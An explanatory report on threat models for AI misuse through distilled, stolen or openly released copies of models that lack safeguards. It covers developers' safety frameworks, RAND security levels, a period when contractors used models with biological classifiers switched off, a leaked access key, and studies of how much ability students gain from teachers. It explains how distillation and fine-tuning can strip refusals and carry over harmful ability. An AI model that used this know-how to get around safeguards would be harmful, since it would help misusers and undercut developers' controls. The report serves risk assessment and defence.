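# Threat models for AI misuse through copied or distilled models without safeguards

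## Copies without safeguards, and what a threat model does

Developers of advanced AI models add safeguards against misuse, which is deliberate use to cause harm, such as getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These safeguards apply only to that model and the service through which people reach it. An unsafeguarded copy is a model that has all or part of a guarded model's dangerous ability but lacks working safeguards. The term covers exact duplicates of a file, new models that imitate the guarded one, and models that reach the same ability independently. A developer that wants to know how much harm its work could lead to has to consider all of these. It does so with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what result.

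### Weights and safeguards

A trained AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it by training it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) places the ways of sharing a model on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, customers send it requests through an application or a programming interface (API), and some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on their own data, without giving them the weights. A model is usually called closed if its weights are private and people can use it only through its developer's service. It is called open-weight if anyone can download the weights. Most open-weight models are not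 fully open source, because their developers don't release the training data and code.

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can update the filters, cut off a customer, watch for suspicious patterns or shut the model down. Once the weights are published, other people can download the model, copy it, modify it and host it where the developer cannot monitor it.

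Model-level safeguards are in the weights. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. Developers can also filter certain dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or try to make a trained model unlearn it. System-level safeguards run outside the model, on computers that the developer controls. They include classifiers that scan requests and answers for signs of harm, account monitoring, and bans. Developers of closed models use both layers because each sometimes fails. If a user finds a wording that gets past the model's refusals, a classifier may still catch the answer.

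OpenAI's documents reflect the same division. Its "system cards" for closed models cover both the model and the protections around it. For the open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025, OpenAI published a model card instead. The *gpt-oss model card* warns that businesses may have to add their own safeguards to match those in OpenAI's service.

### How distillation copies a skill

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide unauthorised copying of this kind into three phases. The copier first prepares prompts that call on the abilities it wants, for example a large collection of programming problems. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers. Then it trains the student on the pairs of prompt and answer, adjusting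 the student's weights until its answers come close to the teacher's. In symbols, with T for the teacher, S for the student and x₁ to x_N for the prompts, the copier looks for the student that minimises

L(S(x₁), T(x₁)) + L(S(x₂), T(x₂)) + … + L(S(x_N), T(x_N)),

where L measures how far the student's answer is from the teacher's. The student may be a new model, but it can equally be an existing one that already handles language and lacks only the particular skill.

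Distillation is not improper in itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation, done inside one company or under licence, from adversarial distillation, done without the permission of the teacher model's developer. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and they can then use the teacher's inner workings as well as its text, including the probability it gives to every possible next word. Adversarial copiers usually disguise their access and normally see only the teacher's answers. AI companies have reported large adversarial campaigns, as in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

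The sum above also explains how a student can gain skill without learning to refuse, because it includes only the prompts that the copier chose. A teacher refuses when someone asks for something harmful, and a collection of programming problems contains few such requests or none. Training on it therefore pushes the student to program like the teacher but teaches it little or nothing about how to respond when a user asks for a nerve agent. The student is even less likely to acquire the teacher's system-level safeguards, since an answer blocked by a classifier is simply missing from the copier's data. This mechanism alone doesn't determine how much *dangerous* skill the student gains along with the harmless kind.

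This is only the default. A student may have refusals from earlier training, and its makers may add more afterwards. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have used distillation to pass on safe behaviour deliberately, but it also finds that training on a teacher's harmless answers can weaken refusals the student already had. Making a student safe therefore takes some extra work. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original protections. It has a commercial interest in stopping illicit distillation, but the reasoning does not depend on that interest.

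Distillation is a form of model extraction, a class of attacks that recover a model's abilities or its parameters (the weights and related numbers) by querying it. Definitions of extraction differ. Zhao and colleagues include imitation of behaviour, while NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines extraction by the aim of learning the model's design and parameters. That aim is far harder to achieve than imitation. NIST describes exact recovery as impossible and cites a proof that even building an exact functional equivalent is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Zhao and colleagues call complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, though an attacker may recover some components.

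A distiller avoids the difficulty of recovering the teacher's weights, because the student only has to do well on the tasks the copier cares about and its weights need not resemble the teacher's. The two attacks would therefore affect safeguards differently. Someone who recovered the teacher's weights would also get its refusal training, which is encoded in them. A distilled student has different weights and whatever refusals its own training happened to produce.

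### Four routes to a copy

A copy can come from training on a model's outputs, from stolen weights, from a modified open release, or from a second developer who builds the same ability independently. Each route affects the original protections differently.

| Route | Model-level safeguards | System-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Training on outputs | Do not come across by default | May interrupt the copying, but have no hold on the finished student |
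| Theft of weights | Arrive with the weights; the thief can try to train them away | Stay behind with the developer |
| Modification of an open release | Arrive with the weights; anyone can try to train them away | Do not come with the weights; each new host must supply its own |
| Independent development | Depend on the second developer | Depend on the second developer |

The first developer's monitoring can help only when the copier trains on the model's outputs, because the copier must then keep querying the service. Monitoring no longer helps once the copier has collected enough answers. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a model extracted this way can run offline, outside the original's access controls and usage limits.

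Theft gives the copier all of the model's capabilities at once. Bengio and colleagues consider the danger similar to that of an open release, but worse because closed models are on average more capable and a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push a company towards caution. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

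Someone who wants to misuse an openly released model does not need to steal it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after publication, so it matters a great deal whether that training survives further training. Filtering the training data may hold up better than training the model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the ability in its weights, whereas a misuser would have to find another source for knowledge the model never acquired. The developer cannot recall a release that turns out to be a mistake. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can pass it on, and nobody has to install the developer's later fixes.

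Independent development is the loosest use of the word "copy" on this list, since nothing passes from one model to the other. It is included because the outcome for a misuser is the same. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, found that safeguards vary greatly from company to company. A person refused by one model may therefore find another that helps.

The routes can also be used in sequence. A thief can publish a stolen model, and a distiller can start with an open-weight model and train it to copy a closed model's skills.

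### From actor to harm

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, describes how to model threats before training a model. The developer lists "threat profiles", each of which names an actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, the help the model could give with each task, and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Tasks are assessed separately because a model may help with only a few of them. Someone who wants a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and a means of spreading the agent, so controls on materials may stop that person even if the model has helped a good deal.

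The guideline lists how the actor obtained the model as a separate item, under protection against unauthorised access. For copies, this step has to be part of the same chain, which then has six links: actor, route, ability, access, act and harm. An actor makes a copy by some route, the copy has some of the original's ability, and somebody gains access to it and uses it in an act that does harm. Any link may fail. A thief may lack the computers to run the stolen model, a student model may have learned to program but learned little virology, and a company may never give outsiders access to its copy. A single chain can be no more probable than its least probable link. But the total risk comes from all the chains together, and blocking one route does not block the others.

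The "actor" in a threat model may be two parties who never meet, one who copies the model and one who does harm with the copy. Suppose a company wants to compete with the maker of a closed model that is very good at programming. It distils the model and publishes the student's weights to win users. Some months later, a criminal downloads them, removes any refusals the model has, and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The copier is the company, which had engineers, money and many computers but meant the hospital no harm, and the misuser is the criminal, who had the motive but could not have carried out the distillation.

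A developer would miss this case if it asked only whether criminals could distil its model, or only whether its competitors meant to attack hospitals, because the correct answer to each question is no. The competitor distils the model, and criminals can use the copy once its weights are published. Anthropic similarly warns that the risk from distilled models multiplies if their makers release them openly. In other cases the copier and the misuser are the same, as when an intelligence service steals weights for its own operations.

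The company in the example also fits two categories in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guideline, unauthorised access and unauthorised use. The guideline defines unauthorised access broadly enough to include obtaining, without permission, information that substantially helps someone recreate a model's capabilities. Elsewhere it reserves the term for intrusions and classes a breach of the terms of service as unauthorised use. A distiller who pays for an account and trains on the answers fits both the broad definition of unauthorised access and the plain sense of unauthorised use. A developer that assigns intrusions to its security team and rule-breaking customers to its misuse team could end up with nobody responsible for the distiller.

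### Uplift, marginal risk, residual risk and lag

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. To measure it, researchers give two groups the same task. One group uses the model, and the other works without it, usually with ordinary internet access. If 10 novices in 100 succeeded without the model and 25 in 100 with it, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. The figure depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. A new model may add little if that group already has a capable open-weight model.

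That dependence also applies to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with other models and tools. Once an unsafeguarded copy is circulating, the next release of equal ability has a small marginal risk, even though overall risk is higher than before the copy was available. Bengio and colleagues warn that total risk can keep rising through such small increments, even though each release looks acceptable compared with the one before it.

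Residual risk is the risk that a developer judges to remain after safeguards are in place. For a closed model, these safeguards include classifiers, monitoring and bans, so a low residual risk applies only to use through the developer's own service, not to a copy without those protections. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* addresses this for open releases by reserving full release for cases where the residual risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and any modified versions others may make, including maliciously fine-tuned ones.

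Lag is the time between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model of similar measured ability. Bengio and colleagues estimated it at less than a year in early 2026, based on prominent benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure general ability, so the lag in a specialised field such as virology could be longer or shorter. During the lag, a developer's safeguards can keep a new ability out of general reach, unless someone steals the weights or distils the ability into an open model first.

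## What developers' risk assessments say about theft, distillation and open release

An AI developer's safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Several developers also publish risk reports or system cards, which apply the framework to particular models. Companies use these documents to decide whether to release a model, to whom and with which protections. The risk level a company announces depends on which routes to misuse it has counted. Misuse through copies is easy to leave out because the harm happens on somebody else's computers.

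Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a security blog, highlights the parts relevant to cyberattacks and theft.

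OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In May, when OpenAI added a second framework to meet new laws in California and the European Union, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The rewrite followed preliminary evidence, disclosed in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

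Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks, and their 2025 editions differ on several points that matter for copied models. Their terms may have changed since, because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, amended its policy four times between February and July 2026.

Because Anthropic publishes both a policy and regular reports on how it applies the policy, its rules can be set beside its practice.

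| Question | Policy, version 3.4 | Risk Report and recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| Does it count stolen weights, and by which attackers? | Yes; from small teams up to states, depending on what the model can do | Current protections aim at criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and leave out the most capable state attackers and sophisticated insiders |
| Does it count distillation? | Only in the list of past changes | Yes; an attack succeeds if it collects about 10,000 transcripts and they improve a model's high-risk skills |
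| Does it count modified open releases? | No provision | Anthropic keeps its own weights private |
| Does the estimate of remaining risk assume that safeguards hold? | The estimate is the risk left after mitigations, and each report must discuss how well they work | Anthropic raised its February rating for one kind of weapons risk after it found classifiers switched off |
| What happens once a rival has released similar ability without safeguards? | Anthropic may weigh this, but must publish the comparison and, if it matters much, get approval from its board and a separate trust | Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5 |

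### Theft of weights

Developers broadly agree that theft matters but plan for different thieves. Many describe the thieves using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The scale ranks a company's security by the strongest attack the company could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
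|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

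RAND's authors considered SL5 impossible at the time and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed the security part of ASL-3 to protect against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. This corresponds most closely to SL3, except that ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. It also does not cover state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, whom Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop.

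The policy recommends more than this for some future models. One of its thresholds covers AI that could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. For such a model, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach security roughly in line with SL4, but itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider set of uses. It could therefore keep its promise and still lose the weights to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic acknowledges that it promises less than it recommends, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

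Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also used RAND's scale, but recommended only about SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. xAI's framework of August 2025 defined its standard by the type of attacker it aimed to stop, a motivated thief not working for a state. These choices are not obviously careless, since strong security is expensive and slows research. But developers who say they protect their weights can mean quite different levels of protection, and the published commitments offer the least protection against theft by states.

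Anthropic's reason for leaving out insiders depends on an assumption about copies. When the company narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025, it argued that its main biological threat model involved large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft. Because only a few employees could steal a model, the company reasoned, they added little to the risk.

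This argument holds only if the thief keeps the weights or passes them to a handful of people. If the thief publishes them, one employee can give an unguarded model to as many people as a jailbreak could, and Anthropic could not patch the stolen copy. The danger therefore depends more on how likely any thief is to publish the weights than on how many people could steal them. The changelog entry doesn't address that likelihood.

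According to the commentary, Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the other ways of getting at a model's abilities. Tighter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to use the model without safeguards or copy it through its answers. A threat model that assesses each defence separately would miss this effect. If a new barrier stops half of all distillers and a tenth of those have the means to attempt a theft instead, part of the risk has shifted to theft.

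### Copying through outputs

RAND's security levels describe how hard it is to steal a model's weights. Distillation requires only the model's outputs, which even a company at SL5 would have to send to its customers.

The usual security controls miss distillation partly because it involves taking far less data than stealing the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, so a tight limit could make the theft slow enough that somebody would probably notice. Ten thousand transcripts of 100 kilobytes each total one gigabyte, a thousandth as much, and the distiller collects them through ordinary use of the model, mixed in with other users' traffic. Most of the other controls, such as two-person approval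 for access to weights and hardware security keys for staff, protect internal systems that the distiller doesn't need to enter.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that distillation could reproduce a model's core abilities without its safety measures. It said that scientific reasoning could be applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and that skill at writing and running code could be applied to cyberattacks. It singled out the collection of a model's written reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of the problem.

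The Forum's members compete with one another and have a shared commercial reason to discourage copying. Their agreement is good evidence that leading developers regard copies without safeguards as a real danger, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because the brief reports no measurements. The Forum says only that a student model's ability depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power it has to train with. It also concedes that every method it lists has harmless uses, which makes detection hard. The brief gives no threshold for when a member should act.

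An early version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to protect models against distillation at ASL-2, the level below the present one. Anthropic removed that commitment in October 2024, explaining that distillation remained a concern for more capable models but that ASL-2 models were not yet capable enough to be potentially harmful. More capable models have since been developed, but Anthropic has not restored the commitment. In its current recommendations on weapons, Anthropic asks developers to show that people will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Neither phrase covers a student model that someone else trained and published, unless "usage" is read very broadly. The policy mentions distillation only in the entry recording the commitment's removal.

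*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful distillation attack as one in which the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, and training on them produces a real improvement on tests of coding, cyberattack or biology skills in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic's defences consist of giving users summaries in place of some of the model's working text. To test them, Anthropic trained base models, which had not yet been taught to act as assistants, on transcripts from its own service and measured how much they improved. With the defences in place, the models gained clearly less in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed.

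This is a better basis for a threat model than counting suspicious accounts, because it measures what a misuser would want. But it leaves the most doubt about biology, where a single success could do the most damage. At the report's cut-off date, the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against attempts to bypass them.

By October the company had more encouraging figures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the amount of data distillers harvest has fallen by around 90 to 99 percent. Ten times as much data gets through at the low end of that range as at the high end. The campaigns Anthropic described in February involved more than 16 million exchanges, and a 99 percent cut to activity on that scale would still leave about 160,000. Exchanges and transcripts are different units,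 so that number can't be compared directly with the 10,000-transcript mark, but it suggests that even a very good filter might let through enough data to matter.

Other companies have also treated distillation as a risk. xAI's 2025 framework included measures against large-scale extraction of the company's models' reasoning, on the grounds that such data lets others reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power.

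### Open releases and the risk that remains

Anthropic's policy has no provision for open-weight releases. It mentions "stolen or modified model weights", but in the context of unauthorised access to Anthropic's own models. The omission is understandable because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. But an open model that learned from Claude is partly an effect of Claude's release, and no threshold in the policy makes Anthropic responsible for estimating that effect.

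Anthropic treats open models mainly as a matter for governments. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it does not seek a ban on open-weight models, but asks for narrower limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic also favours testing, which it thinks would have to be global and include China to work. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it tested how dangerous a deliberately retrained version could become.

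Anthropic reports residual risk, so its ratings depend on safeguards staying in operation. In August 2026 it had to correct one of these ratings for a reason that did not involve a copied model.

From May 2025 until April 2026, the outside workers who rate and correct Claude's answers used the models without the classifiers that block biological misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the recording of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding authorised testing, it found 62 that a newer classifier flagged, and it judged none of them to be concerning misuse.

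Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take repeated work over weeks. That argument is reasonable but limited, because the people involved averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, and many had time for repeated work even if each conversation was brief. The review of transcripts is stronger evidence, but it could cover only what the company had retained.

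The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic now rates the February risk as "low" rather than "very low", the rating it originally published. The February assessment had not considered the feedback platforms. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of the same kind exist.

A distilled or stolen copy creates a similar gap, but one that nobody can close. The developer cannot switch classifiers back on or search transcripts of the copy's use.

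Most of OpenAI's newer safeguards also do not carry over to a copied model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of protection for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and measures to block misuse after release. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

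### What a rival's release changes

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy consisted largely of conditional promises, a principle the company describes as "if-then". If a model passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, regardless of what other developers did.

Version 3 dropped part of that. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes a promise to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological misuse, which applies even if a rival releases a model without safeguards.

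A rival's behaviour can still affect whether Anthropic goes ahead with a model. If the risk from the industry as a whole is high and Anthropic defends its decision partly by arguing that its own model adds little, it must publish how the model's abilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors' models, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major part, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with powers over the company's governance. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the overall risk.

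An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay where necessary until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all relevant competitors have strong protections, it will match them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so. The appendix does not cover a competitor that releases a similarly capable model with weak or no protections, which is the situation copied models are most likely to create.

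Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in a risk area if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are fairly demanding, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year was looser. In it, the company warned that its adoption of the recommended protections might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

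Meta took a different approach in its February 2025 framework, basing its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, meaning one that existing tools did not make possible. Once a rival releases an unguarded model that can help with some attack, a later model of equal ability no longer uniquely enables that attack, so the framework would let Meta release the later model without counting it as dangerous because of that capability.

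Judging each release against the models already available can let total risk rise gradually over a series of releases, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If a copy of a closed model appears with 80 percent of the original's skill at some dangerous task, a release at 85 percent looks like a small step, and so does a later one at 90. Anthropic's rule partly addresses this by requiring the report to include absolute risk, however small the company's own contribution. The public can then see the total, although no company has to stop because of it.

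### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called the model the company's most capable to date and described a striking leap in its test scores. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic initially considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they were much better at finding security weaknesses.

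Part of this can be explained without reference to copies, because Anthropic waited until its safeguards were ready for a model of this kind. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. The two models have identical weights. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the difference is that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation.

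But the weakness of Anthropic's own safeguards would explain only why it held the model back, not why it hurried defenders into using it. Glasswing makes most sense if Anthropic expected others to have similar abilities before long, whether they developed them independently or copied them. If a defender finds and repairs a software flaw in May, a criminal who gets an equally capable model in December can't exploit it. A limited release therefore lets defenders make repairs during the lag between closed and open models.

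OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since made this reasoning explicit. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last, and urges governments to help them find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. The argument is strongest for software, where a fix can remove the weakness completely. No comparable fix exists for people's vulnerability to a new pathogen. Vaccines and protective equipment take longer to prepare, so a head start of a few months is worth less in biology than in computer security.

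A limited release should also make distillation harder, because a distiller needs many of the model's answers and only a few organisations have access. This protection depends on keeping access as narrow as the company intends. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the key made Mythos Preview reachable for about two weeks. The contractors did not get to the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The delay was in discovering the problem, and The Next Web reports that an outside tip alerted the company.

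Fable 5's refusal to discuss distillation is a modest obstacle to copying. It may keep a copier from getting advice on how to train the student model. But a copier who wants that model to program well can send ordinary programming questions that never mention distillation, so the developer needs other ways to detect the copying.

Anthropic extended its caution to later models at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A pause gives defenders extra time only until a rival has the same abilities, so they gain just a month if a rival is a month behind.

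### Whether to relax safeguards when others have none

If a copy without safeguards is already available, a developer might ask why its own model should keep refusing requests that the copy will answer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* hints at this complaint when it says that Mythos 5 remains invitation-only while GLM 5.3, which it considers equally capable, is openly available.

One argument for relaxing safeguards is that they can hinder legitimate users without stopping criminals. A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask Fable 5 the same question about a security flaw. If it refuses both and the criminal turns to an open model, the safeguard has slowed only the hospital, unless the hospital uses the open model too. A second argument is that customers may leave a strict developer for a lax one, and the industry may end up with the lax developer's standards anyway. Anthropic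 gave a similar reason for no longer making all its commitments unconditional.

How strong the case is depends on how many people would really switch and how good the copy is, and a little arithmetic makes the relation clear. Let N be the number of people who would like to use AI in an attack. The guarded model, if its safeguards were gone, would raise each one's chance of success by g. The copy raises it by c, which is usually smaller. Of the people whom the guarded model refuses, a share s go on to use the copy. If the safeguards work perfectly, AI adds N × s × c successful attacks. If the developer drops them, everyone uses the better model and AI adds N × g. Dropping the safeguards therefore adds

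N × (g − s × c)

successful attacks. Take 100 people, with g at 10 percentage points, c at 6 points and half of those refused moving on to the copy. The result is 100 × (0.10 − 0.03), or 7 more successful attacks. If the safeguards stop only some of the people who try, the number shrinks in proportion. It reaches zero only when the copy is as good as the original and everybody who meets a refusal switches to it.

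The figures are invented, but the relation shows why equal scores on a general benchmark do not settle the matter. A copy may match the original in programming but fall well short in virology. Many would-be attackers may also lack the knowledge to set up an open model on their own computers, though this obstacle shrinks once a company offers the model as a convenient service. Developers know little about s in particular, and anyone who argues for relaxing safeguards by treating s as 1 is assuming the main point they need to prove.

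Besides refusing requests, safeguards include monitoring, which can reveal an attack in time to warn the victims. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. According to the commentary, the company has already caught several that no single request would have revealed. Monitoring remains useful after an unguarded copy appears as long as some attackers keep using the guarded service, as careless ones often will.

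Relaxing safeguards could also make the copies more dangerous. If the developer stopped blocking dangerous answers, copiers could collect them directly and train on them, and the next copy might be better at the tasks where the previous one was weak. Restoring the safeguards later would not remove the answers copiers had already collected.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull other developers upward by showing that responsible practices are possible, which he calls a "Race to the Top". As evidence, he says that rivals become interested in a safety practice after job candidates turn them down over it. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he is not a neutral source. The effect would also be weaker on developers that don't recruit from the same people or sell to the same customers, including some of those most likely to make unguarded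 copies. The argument still has some force among the large American companies, where a leader that lowered its safeguards would give the others an excuse to lower theirs.

On balance, the case for relaxing safeguards generally is weak while copied models remain less capable in the most dangerous fields, but it grows stronger in any field where they catch up. Copies will most likely catch up first in computer security, which is also where refusals hinder defenders most. Biology is different because fewer legitimate users need the blocked answers and one successful misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic took this cautious approach when it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, citing some uncertainty about its assessment of the risk.

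A developer can also loosen its safeguards only for some people. Anthropic's policy lets it exempt trusted users from its classifiers, and access to Mythos 5 works similarly. This can give a hospital's security team the access it needs without giving it to criminals, provided that someone checks who the users are. Anthropic had left that check to its vendors for the 50,000 people who worked without biological classifiers until April 2026.

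## Experiments on how much ability passes from one model to another

The danger of a distilled copy depends on how much of its teacher's ability it picks up. Since 2023, researchers have measured this by training their own student models, which are usually small and usually trained on harmless subjects such as mathematics. Early students mostly learned to imitate their teachers' style, but later ones, trained on a teacher's worked reasoning, scored close to the teacher on some difficult tests.

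### The first cheap copies

*Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University (2023), showed how little a copy could cost. The teacher was text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, and the student was Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave the teacher 175 tasks written by people and had it produce more in the same style, which yielded 52,000 examples for less than $500. Training the student took three hours on eight graphics chips and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers blind, and the trained student, Alpaca, won 90 comparisons to the teacher's 89.

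The Alpaca team said it had not designed adequate safety measures for the model. The public demonstration used a content filter from OpenAI, which the researchers acknowledged people could bypass once they had the weights or had trained their own version. The team later took the demonstration down, partly because the filter was not good enough.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on results like the 90–89 score in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published two months after Alpaca. They trained students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Paid raters judged about 70 percent of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

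The raters had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the LLaMA model did so 13 percent of the time before it was trained on ChatGPT's answers and 81 percent of the time afterward. The trained student's answers were fluent and confident, and non-experts easily missed the errors in them. Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to the small amount of data, roughly a thousandth of what is used in a model's original training. In their view, such brief training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Using a larger student model improved the results far more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

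The team collected much of its data from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, which required no requests to OpenAI. A provider can't detect this kind of copying by monitoring its service.

### The share of the gap closed

A student's final score does not reveal how much it learned from its teacher, because it may have been nearly as good before. A more informative measure is the share of the original gap that training closed:

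share = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

Gudibande and colleagues also trained students on about 6,000 factual questions and answers like those in one test. The 13-billion-parameter student's score on that test rose from 20 to 27 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. The student therefore closed (27 − 20) ÷ (31 − 20), or 64 percent, of the gap. When the same model was trained on general conversations instead, its score fell to 15 percent, which widened the gap by 45 percent. Copying one skill takes much less data than copying the whole model.

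*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) found an even higher share on a narrow task, predicting which parts of a document readers pay attention to. The teacher combined the scores of five frontier models. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's scores for 10,000 documents kept 90 percent of the teacher's advantage over the study's baseline and did about as well as the best of the five models alone.

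Harmless skills are easier to study, but researchers can also measure how much harmful ability passes between models. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a guarded model's outputs can raise its harmful ability, closing about 40 percent of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model.

The measure becomes erratic when teacher and student start with similar scores, and it weights every point on a test equally. If the hardest tenth of a task stops most attackers, a student that closes 90 percent of the gap may still be of little use to them.

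### Training on worked reasoning

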